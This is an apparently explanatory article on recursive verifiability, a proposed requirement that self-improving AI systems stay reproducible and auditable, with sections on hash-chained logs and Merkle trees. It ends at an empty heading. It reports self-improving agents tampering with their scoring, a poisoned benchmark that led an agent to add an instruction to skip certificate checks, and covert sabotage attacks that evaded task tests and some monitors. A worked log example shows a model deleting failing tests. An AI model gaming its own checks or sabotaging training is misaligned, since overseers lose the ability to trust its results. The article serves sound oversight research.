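# Recursive verifiability as a requirement for self-improving AI

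## What a self-improving AI changes about itself

Recursive verifiability is a proposed requirement for self-improving AI systems. After every change a system makes, an outsider should be able to reproduce and audit the system as well as before. Masayuki Hatta named the requirement in a June 2026 paper on reproducible builds, a software-security practice. A system is self-improving if the changes it keeps, either to itself or to the process that trains it, shape its later versions. Each change it keeps is a self-modification.

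In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people do, and so could start an "intelligence explosion". For decades this was only theory. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that parts of self-improvement are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on text they wrote themselves and rewrite the software that surrounds them.

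### Training and testing a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. The training code feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly in that direction. It repeats this, one batch at a time, for a very large number of steps.

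The training code sets the rule by which the weights change. Data selection determines which examples the model is trained on, in what proportions and in what order, so the same code run on different data produces a different model. The evaluation harness is the code and tests that run a candidate version, score it, record the score and determine whether it is kept. The harness doesn't change the weights directly, but whoever controls it controls which versions are kept.

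During a long run, the training code regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state (the running totals that the update rule carries from one step to the next). Engineers can resume from a checkpoint after a crash. Training also uses randomness, for instance to set the first weights and shuffle the data. Computers mostly produce this randomness with a formula that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed and the formula can repeat the shuffle.

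A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two people with copies of an enormous checkpoint can find out whether the copies match by comparing their hashes, which are only a few dozen characters long.

Hashes make reproducible builds useful. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a file that a computer can run but people mostly can't read. A build is reproducible when anyone who starts from the same source, tools and settings gets the same file, bit for bit. Users then don't have to trust the publisher about what is in a program, because someone else can rebuild it and compare hashes. A mismatch shows that something differed, which could be a harmless timestamp or a back door. For a trained model, the code, data and seeds roughly correspond to the source, and the weights to the finished file.

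### The loop, and what it can change

Each round of self-improvement starts with a proposed change to the system. The system runs with the change, and the evaluation harness scores the result, then keeps or discards the change. The next round starts from the resulting version. Human engineers have long improved AI in much the same way, but now software proposes the changes and, in some systems, does part of the evaluation.

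Chen and colleagues stress that "better" in the loop means better according to some evaluator, and they trace the failures of self-improving systems to this dependence on the evaluator. Nothing in the loop guarantees that a change is better in any ordinary sense.

A self-modification can land in four places:

- Agent code. A bare model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, memory and standing instructions, and the agent code is everything around the model that makes this work. People can read it, and an edit takes effect at once. (Many papers call this surrounding code the "harness", which has nothing to do with the evaluation harness.)
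- Weights. Further training changes them, and the change then goes wherever the model goes. Nobody can simply read a list of altered numbers and say what the model has learned.
- Data. A system can write its own training examples or choose among existing ones. This does nothing until the next training run, and then it can affect every weight.
- The procedure that proposes or judges changes. It covers how the system diagnoses its failures, what it tries next and which tests count. An edit here affects every later round.

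Chen and colleagues distinguish self-improving systems mainly by whether they change the procedure that improves them. A system that improves against a fixed, external evaluator is engaged in "bounded self-refinement". The process becomes "open-ended recursive self-improvement" when the system also rewrites the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and has no fixed reference point outside itself.

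### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that edits its own agent code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. If an agent's model learned to work with a different setup, even an obviously useful tool may make the agent perform worse, and no proof will show in advance whether it does. So they replaced the proof with a test and borrowed the search method from Darwinian evolution.

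The machine starts with one deliberately basic coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. The machine then works in rounds.

1. The search procedure picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its benchmark score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
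2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives that proposal back as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The harness tests the child, first on ten tasks to see whether it can still edit code at all, and on more tasks if it looks strong.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive. The procedure discards the others.

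A new agent doesn't have to outperform its parent to enter the archive, so the archive grows into a family tree that includes some mediocre agents. Zhang and colleagues intend this, because a weak agent can have a feature that becomes useful only many rounds later.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains came from mundane features: better editing tools, better handling of long inputs, and a form of peer review. Two control versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the system never got better at modifying itself. The other kept no archive of earlier agents, so every round built on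 the latest one.

Those scores are low by today's standards. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes SWE-bench as saturated, meaning that models now score close to 100%. The comparison with the controls is still useful because it suggests that an agent's earlier edits helped it make later ones.

Much of the system stayed fixed. The underlying language model was frozen, so any gains came from changes to code that a person can read. The agents also couldn't edit the rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this for later because of the computing power required and the added complexity. Their design also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. That assumption fails if an agent tampers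 with the scoring, which researchers have caught some such systems doing.

This is close to the easiest case for an auditor, because each agent has a known parent and each change is an edit to a codebase.

### Opening up the data, the weights and the search

Later systems can change more of their own parts. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Escher-Loop, that optimize several components at once. The paper's own system, MetaRSI-v1, has separate operators for data, agent code and weights, and each may write only to its own. The data operator turns the system's experience into checked training records. The agent-code operator patches the system prompt, memory, built-in tools, skills and any external tools. The weights operator retrains the model within set bounds.

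A scheduling agent decides the order in which the operators run and rewrites how each one diagnoses failures and proposes changes. Another agent revises the scheduling policy after each term of improvement. The language model that the system is improving is also used for all the model-driven roles. Only the final evaluator is isolated from the operators.

Tan and colleagues give a practical reason for combining changes to the agent code with retraining. Extra agent code takes up room in the model's input every time it runs, while retraining can damage abilities the model already had. They propose adding a feature to the agent code, collecting examples of the new behavior, training the behavior into the weights, and then deleting the feature. The model keeps the ability after the readable code is gone, so an auditor who looked only at the latest agent code would find no trace of where the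 ability came from. This problem doesn't arise with the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its model is frozen.

Most of the field still works within narrower limits. In 69% of the 45 systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, the feedback comes from something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure that generates improvements is nearly always a fixed program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a separate survey, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It also finds that existing studies have not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

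### How much of AI development AI now does

Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can learn about self-improvement inside the companies that build the strongest models only from what those companies publish. Anthropic has published a fair amount.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into its codebase before February 2025 and above 80% by May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the share at 90% in early November. An AI-generated Chinese market bulletin, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), traces the figure to Anthropic's amended stock-market filing, which it summarizes as giving Claude's share of contributions in September as more than 90%. The bulletin adds that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

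Producing 45 times as much code yields far less than 45 times as much progress. Anthropic itself said that an earlier and much smaller figure, eight times as much code, almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

The nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure the progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is the best outside evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the central estimate is that capabilities on well-specified tasks are advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

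Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

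The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is even less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably mattering more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. On the simplest reading of these numbers, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times. The estimated effect is large, but it rests on a guess about a redacted record.

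Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead and that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the trend carries over, because the measured gains are in tasks with automatically checkable answers and training now targets those tasks. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who wrote them graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, continuing with approaches that had plainly failed.

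Anthropic's tests fit both views. In one, Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. In another test, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents are already better than people at improving a fixed score, but there is much less evidence that they can choose the right score.

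The division of labor inside Anthropic looks similar. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude led about a quarter of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the task. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the share had been below 1% in February, and that none of the measured work ran fully autonomously. These figures come from Claude models' ratings of about 15,000 sampled tasks.

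A system that sets its own goals, rewrites its own tests and trains its successor without anyone's approval is the extreme case, and no laboratory has shown one. People at Anthropic still choose the problems and review much of the work, but their share of the reviewing is shrinking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look and passes about 50 of them to a person.

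## What recursive verifiability demands, and the argument for it

In *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI*, Hatta (2025) listed seven problems that self-improving systems would create for governing how AI uses data. One was that each round of self-improvement can change both the system and the way it handles data, so the usual ways of tracing where data came from may stop working. Near the end, Hatta suggested in two sentences that rules could require complete reproducibility, with duties modeled on copyleft. Ten months later, in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) developed this suggestion into seven requirements, the sixth of which is recursive verifiability.

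### The comparison with copyleft

Copyleft is a way of licensing software. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* gives the reason for it. If programmers give a program away without conditions, anyone can make a few changes and sell the result as a closed product, and the people who get that version lose the freedoms the programmers intended. A copyleft license lets anyone copy and change the program, but whoever distributes a changed version must do so under the same terms, so the condition also applies to every later version that is distributed.

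Hatta argues that a duty to hand over source code gives people real power to study and change the programs they run only because they can build those programs from the source. But a large language model's weights depend on the code, data, settings, random numbers, software and hardware together. Someone with only a few of these can't rebuild the model, or even confirm that the published weights came from the published procedure.

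AI also makes copyleft easier to avoid. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, used a coding agent to rewrite the library in about five working days and released it under a license without copyleft. An automated comparison found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well to call the rewrite independent. Hatta reasons that if a license can't stop an AI from rewriting other people's code, it is even less able to constrain an AI that rewrites its own training code, data selection or evaluation harness.

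Copyleft passes a legal term from each version to the next, and Hatta wants recursive verifiability, a technical property, to spread the same way. But a copyright holder can sue someone who ignores a license, while a technical property has no such legal protection. Someone would have to build a gate that rejects changes that break the property, or write a law that punishes them. Hatta's proposal leaves open how the requirement would be enforced.

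### The seven requirements

Hatta writes the requirements for "AGI", meaning any system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication.

- R1, complete input enumeration. Developers list, in machine-readable form, everything that determines the trained system, including the exact training data, the settings, the starting weights or seed, and the software and hardware.
- R2, deterministic training. The declared inputs give the declared weights, bit for bit. Where scale makes this infeasible, developers state how much numerical difference they allow and which statistical test they use.
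- R3, toolchain and hardware binding. Developers name the specific hardware and software, or supply replacement libraries that remove the differences between machines.
- R4, third-party attestation. Outside organizations retrain the system, or at least run it, and publish hashes of what they get.
- R5, trajectory logging. An append-only, signed log holds every checkpoint, every change the system makes to its training code and every dataset it creates or selects for itself.
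- R6, recursive verifiability.
- R7, sustainable cost. The demands start with small models and let checkers rebuild only samples of the training history.

Hatta considers R1 to R5 engineering problems, some much closer to a solution than others. R6 is a research target, and R7 limits how fast and how widely anyone can impose the others.

In Hatta's words, R6 means that "the verification property must itself be preserved under self-improvement". If a system rewrites its training code, the new code must also give reproducible results, and outsiders must be able to audit the rewrite itself. R6 goes beyond the log that R5 demands, because it limits which changes the system may make. A system that kept a complete and accurate log would satisfy R5, but it would violate R6 if one of the logged changes was a switch to a training method nobody could repeat.

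Hatta admits that no architecture proposed so far obviously satisfies R6, and connects R6 to unsolved problems about "tiling agents", which build successors they have reason to trust. Hatta claims only that R6 is the right goal.

Nobody else appears to have adopted the term or published a reply in the six months since Hatta's paper. The paper isn't among the four new studies in the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice, or the three in its July report (Reproducible Builds, 2026). Similar ideas have come up independently. For example, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets out a few properties that every release of such a system has to preserve. But in their survey, Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical literature on auditable evidence about what a training loop is improving.

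### A formal statement

Let V(S) mean "system S is reproducible and its history is auditable", and let m(S) be the system that results from making change m to S. R6 then has two parts:

- V(S₀) is true, where S₀ is the system before it has changed itself at all.
- For every system S and every change m that the rules permit, if V(S) is true, then V(m(S)) is true.

The argument has the form of a proof by induction. The starting system has the property and no permitted step can remove it, so every later version has it too.

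Whether a system passes depends on which changes count as "permitted". A system that may change nothing passes trivially if it starts out reproducible and auditable, while one that may change anything fails because it could delete the log. Hatta answers that R6 restricts legitimate changes to those that preserve the property. But if "permitted" just means "preserves V", the second condition is true by definition, and the whole difficulty is then working out which changes preserve V.

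V covers the history as well as the current version, so one change that can't be verified prevents full verification of every later version. If nobody can replay change 400, nobody can fully check version 500, however careful the later changes were. An auditor can agree to start from version 400, but then has to trust everything that went into it.

For a similar reason, the tolerance in R2 has to be set in advance for the whole chain of changes. If each change could loosen it slightly, every step would look acceptable while the property was gradually lost.

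The formula also leaves out time. F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps, rebuilds each app from source when publishing it and tests whether the result is identical. In a study summarized by Reproducible Builds, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once passed this test. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those still matched, so about 22% of the versions no longer passed, although nobody had changed them. Missing dependencies (other software the app needs) caused most of the failed builds. A self-improving system could lose V in the same way, even if it made no changes.

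### Passing every check so far, and being unable to fail

The claim that a system meets R6 can be weak or strong. In the weak form, something outside the system checks each change, and the system has kept only changes that passed. In the strong form, the system cannot make a change that breaks V.

*EPOCH* (2026), which describes an automated search for better solutions, sets out the reasoning behind the weak form. The search starts from a version that has passed a set of checks and replaces it only with a candidate that has also passed them. By induction, the version it keeps has always passed. These checks concern correctness rather than reproducibility, but the same reasoning applies to both, as does the limit that the guarantee is "intentionally relative" to the checker. If the checker misses some class of inputs, a version that passed every check can still fail on them. If the checker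 is wrong, passing shows only that the search followed its own rules.

*InfraRSI* (2026) is closer to what Hatta has in mind, because it has an AI edit the infrastructure that trains models. An independent offline audit validated cryptographic receipts and rejudged 1,212 stored runs. Rejudging a run can catch a wrong verdict, but it can't show that anyone could reproduce the run.

The strong form covers changes that nobody has tried yet, so passing a thousand checks doesn't establish it. Someone would have to prove that the checker catches every change that breaks V, and that the system can't edit the checker or get around it. That proof would still depend on something staying fixed. When a system revises its own criteria, it has to judge the revision by some criterion, and *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) concludes that any definite guarantee about self-modification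 is relative to a context that stays stable during the judgment. For R6, the natural candidate for that context is a fixed verifier, a checking program that the system cannot change.

Hatta states R6 in its strong form, but systems like these support at most the weak form. *CrossAudit* (2026), a protocol in which AI models from different companies audit AI-run science, has a good rule for avoiding this confusion. It uses "invariant" only for what the protocol requires an implementation to do, not for what an implementation has achieved.

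### Reproducible, traceable, understandable, safe

R6 requires a system to be reproducible and traceable. A system is reproducible if an outsider can repeat its training and get the same result, and traceable if a record shows what changed, what made the change and on what evidence. A system can meet R6 without being understandable or safe, though people might expect it to be both. It is understandable if people can explain why it behaves as it does, and safe if using it doesn't cause serious harm.

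Suppose a system replaces its optimizer with several thousand lines of code that it wrote. The new code trains better models, the log is complete, and an outside laboratory that repeats the training gets the same hash, but nobody knows why the code works. The system still meets R6, because replaying code doesn't require understanding it.

Now suppose another system keeps failing geometry tests and adds geometry problems to its training data. It records the failures, the decision and the better score that followed, and the engineers who review the change agree with it. But the training run used thousands of chips, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic give a second run different weights. Unless the difference falls within a tolerance declared beforehand, this change violates R6, even though most reviewers would much prefer it to the mysterious optimizer. *HELIX* (2026), a system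 that improves a model and its agent code together, links each run to its recipe, software versions, trace and the verifier's verdict, so an auditor can see which change led to which result. Even records this detailed wouldn't make the geometry run repeatable.

A real experiment has produced a system that is replayable, well understood and harmful. It used Hyperagents, in which one agent can edit both its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Roesner and Kohno poisoned the Hyperagents benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because no independent party vouches for them. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction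 and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

The cause was a written instruction, and the researchers knew where it came from. With perfect logs and exact replay, an outsider could have reproduced every insecure version. That would help an investigator find out when the instruction appeared and confirm that the poisoned tasks caused it, but only after somebody suspected a problem.

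### The argument, step by step

Hatta's case for R6 is spread across the paper. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Nobody can audit a large model by reading it.
2. So an audit has to check the procedure that produced the model.
3. A self-improving system changes that procedure.
4. So every change has to leave the procedure as checkable as it was before.

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion is only about what outsiders can check. The agents that skipped certificate checks could satisfy it. So could a system that never improved, or one that got steadily worse in a reproducible way. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) separates what a successor's checks accept from how reliably the selection process identifies an improvement, and R6 doesn't address the second.

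Nobody can read a trillion weights, but interpretability researchers have ways to work out what parts of a network do. The results that Pu and colleagues collect are mixed. Researchers can change a particular behavior by locating and editing parts of a model. They have also written compact proofs about how well a model performs, though only for one small, simplified network. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity can switch on pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of how it works. Asking the model isn't reliable either. Models' reports about themselves predict their learned behavior in controlled tasks, but in more natural settings their written reasoning can justify contradictory answers.

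All this weakens the claim a little, from "nobody can read it" to "nobody can read enough of it to vouch for the whole". The weaker claim is still enough for the argument, but it doesn't apply to agent code, which people can read.

Anyone with access to a model can test its behavior without knowing how it came about, so Hatta goes too far in writing that "the only available form of audit is procedural." Tests also show what the model does, which replay alone doesn't. The better argument for procedural checks is that tests miss things. Pu and colleagues describe RSI Control Arena, a set of experiments on covert sabotage during the training of a successor model. Some attacks succeeded without hurting performance on the assigned task, so a test of that task would not have caught them. Monitors did better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but still missed some attacks.

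If a system's gains grow from round to round, it may have become better at improving itself, or it may have reached a state from which any procedure would have made fast progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows mathematically that no test of the finished system can determine which happened. In the paper's example, states A and B both score zero, and every improvement procedure gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. An auditor who sees the early procedure work on A and the later one work on B will credit the later one with an extra 0.7, although the two are equally good.

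The auditor has to start the old procedure and the new one from the same state, with the same budget, and compare the results. Watching more runs of the same kind can't replace this comparison. Tan and colleagues did it with two copies of one system in their MetaRSI work, where the updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The comparison requires a saved copy of an old version and an old procedure that still runs, which is close to what Hatta's first five requirements would provide.

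Few studies of self-improving AI make controlled comparisons or evaluate repeated runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies whose authors call their systems recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 made the comparison from identical starting points with equal budgets. Across all 90, only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the loop on anything beyond its development scores, and 73% either ran the loop once or didn't give the number of runs. An AI model did much of the classification behind these figures, and its initial classifications matched the final human-checked ones only 81% of the time in a sample of 30 studies. In that sample, 14% met the rerun standard, compared with 22% across all 90.

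Procedural checks can also miss problems. Replaying the training can show that the declared data produce the declared weights, but the data may still be poisoned, and nobody can read billions of training documents any more than they can read the weights. Ordinary software has the same weakness. Muto and Suzaki, whose work appears in the June report from Reproducible Builds, warn that rebuilding a program may reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. Hatta's procedural audit therefore moves part of the reading problem from the weights to the data. This step of the argument would be easier to defend if it claimed that an audit has to check the procedure as well as the behavior.

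Not all self-improving systems change their own training. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It could add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which leaves its training unchanged. It could change the rule that picks its training examples, which affects how later versions learn. Or it could change the procedure that revises such rules, which also affects every later revision. Hatta's argument applies to the changes in training but not to the added instruction.

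In 58% of the 90 studies, the system changed some part of itself, such as its weights, agent code or memory. In another 28%, it changed a component that it later used, and in the remaining 14% it improved something separate. These categories group edits to training with edits to memory, so we can't tell from them how common Hatta's case is. That case exists in industry, at least with people in charge. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, that its team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions.

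A human engineer can ruin reproducibility as easily as an AI can. The requirement singles out changes that an AI makes because an AI can make far more of them than a team of people can review, and there may be no engineer who remembers why a particular change was made.

Pu and colleagues write that when a system revises the mechanism behind its updates, people have to recheck the earlier explanations, evaluations and oversight procedures. That supports Hatta only in part, because rechecking a property is different from requiring every version to inherit it. A developer could let a system change itself freely for a month, use the resulting code and data to train a new model from random weights, and let outsiders reproduce that one training run. The released model would be reproducible even if most earlier versions were not. This seems to be the most serious objection to demanding the property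 at every step.

The best reply is that later versions inherit flaws too. In the Hyperagents experiment, the bad instruction remained after the bad benchmark was gone. If nobody can reproduce the ancestor that wrote the fresh model's data, outsiders can confirm that the data produced the model and still not know why the data look the way they do. How much this matters depends on how much of an old version's behavior passes to new ones through the data and code it leaves behind. On this reasoning, R6 is easiest to defend for changes whose products later versions reuse, and hardest for experiments the system throws away.

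## Recording every self-modification

An outsider can't reproduce or audit an unrecorded change, so recursive verifiability depends first on the log that R5 requires. Hatta compares this log to the public logs of website certificates but doesn't list what an entry should contain. Other work on AI provenance and agent records covers most of the fields an entry needs.

### What an entry contains

Each entry has to identify the system before the change, the system after it, and how one became the other.

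- Position: the entry's number, the time, and the hash of the previous entry.
- State: hashes of the code, data, evaluation harness and weights, before and after the change.
- Proposal: the model that proposed the change, the prompt it received, and its full output, including the edit.
- Conditions: the settings, random seeds, software versions and hardware.
- Results: the test scores of the old and new versions, with the raw outputs behind them.
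- Decision: keep or discard, the rule behind the decision, and the person or program that applied it.
- Signatures: from the program that wrote the entry and from anyone who approved the change.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar list of claims for training runs. Developers would sign the claims and tie them to the hash of the resulting file, so that nobody can attach one model's history to another model. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) also ties each result to the version of the program that verified it. Without the version, an auditor can't tell whether two scores came from the same test.

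A log entry can be useless if it leaves out the details of what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the answer. An entry that reads "changed the data filter" without including the filter has the same defect.

The model's reasoning also seems worth logging for self-modifications, though this is less obvious. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the action a model proposed, the command that ran and any human approval. It leaves out the reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. A developer that logs its own model doesn't face that ban, and in the sabotage experiments described earlier, monitors did better when they could see the agent's reasoning.

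### A three-entry example

Suppose a coding model improves itself against a harness of 1,000 tests. C is the hash of its training code, D is the hash of its data and the filter that selects that data, H is the hash of the harness, and W is the hash of its weights.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | New learning-rate schedule | Filter now drops files under 20 lines | Deletes 40 tests as "unreliable" |
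| Training code | C₀ → C₁ | C₁ | C₁ |
| Data | D₀ | D₀ → D₁ | D₁ |
| Harness | H₀ | H₀ | H₀ → H₁ |
| Weights | W₀ → W₁ | W₁ → W₂ | W₂ |
| Passed before | 610 of 1,000 | 634 of 1,000 | 641 of 1,000 |
| Passed after | 634 of 1,000 | 641 of 1,000 | 641 of 960 |
| Decision | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Entry 3 raises the pass rate from 64.1% to 66.8%, but the weights are the same before and after, so the model didn't get better. The number of passes didn't change either. If the recorded scores are right, the model had failed all 40 deleted tests. That should make an auditor suspicious, though the tests may really have been broken. The auditor has to read them to find out, which is possible only if the developer kept the old harness.

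The auditor can also see that the scores in entries 1 and 2 came from the same harness, so they are comparable. Each entry starts from the state where the previous one ended, so there is no sign in the log of a missing change.

The hashes identify the files, but they don't show that code C₁ and data D₀ produced weights W₁. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger with the batch, scores and weight hash for each recorded step, but states that such records don't establish that anyone ran the computation correctly. Someone has to repeat the training to check that.

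The auditor also can't tell how many filters the model tried before entry 2. If it tried 50 and logged only the best one, a gain of 7 tests in 1,000 could easily be luck, so the log should include rejected changes, although R5 doesn't clearly require them. The entries also don't show how the filter affected abilities that the tests don't cover.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Every entry contains the hash of the previous entry, which makes the log a hash chain. If someone later edits entry 2 to raise 641 to 741, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The forger can update the hash stored in entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own hash, so the forger must also update every later entry.

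Anyone with a fast computer and the signing key can alter an entry and rebuild the chain from that point. The chain therefore protects the history only if somebody else has kept a later hash to compare with. The newest entry is the least protected because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the tenth, which was the final event.

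Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor has to work through nearly all the entries after it. A Merkle tree shortens this:

1. Hash every entry.
2. Pair neighboring hashes, and hash each pair.
3. Repeat with the results until a single hash, the root, remains.

If eight entries have hashes h₁ to h₈, then h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and the root is H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈).

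Suppose an auditor has entry 3 and the published root. The log's operator supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the tree. To fake this, the operator would have to find made-up hashes that combine into the published root, which no known computer could do with a sound hash function.

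Proving that an entry is present among eight takes three hashes because 8 = 2³. In general, a proof for n entries takes at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it takes 30 hashes.

The same tree can show that nobody has removed or altered an old entry. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h₁₂₃₄, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor checks that H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) equals the new root. If anyone had changed the first four entries, the two hashes would differ. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, states that this "consistency proof" contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries, or 21 for a million entries.

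### How Certificate Transparency uses them

When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these. An authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can issue a certificate to someone who doesn't own the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the site's real owner can spot a false one.

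Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes how certificates are logged. The certificate authority sends a new certificate to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two such promises. Each log then adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs the new root. Monitors watch the logs for suspicious certificates. According to MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ*, auditors keep the last signed root they saw and ask for proof that the current log extends it, which an operator who has deleted an entry can't supply.

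As Educated Guesswork points out, a log's signed promise to add a certificate doesn't prove that the log ever added it. Certificate Transparency allows promises in place of proof so that certificate authorities don't have to wait. A self-improving system that retrains for hours can easily wait for an inclusion proof, which newer logs provide, according to Valsorda.

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, showing one to regulators and the other to everyone else. Each log is consistent with its own past, so both groups' checks succeed. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't prevent this. The usual remedy is to have outside witnesses countersign each root, but only if it extends the last one they signed. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians run 15 small devices built for this purpose. If readers require signatures from 8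 of 15 witnesses, an operator with two histories needs 8 signatures on each, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

Witnesses don't read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs", so someone who understands the entries has to examine all of them. For website certificates, the site's owner can do this because they know which ones are genuine. No outsider has such knowledge of a self-improving system's changes. A better example to follow is the firmware log for a small computer called the USB Armory. Each entry names the source code, the build tools and the hash of the finished program, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare the hashes. Whether this check would work for trained models depends on whether outsiders can repeat the training.

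### Logs for AI agents

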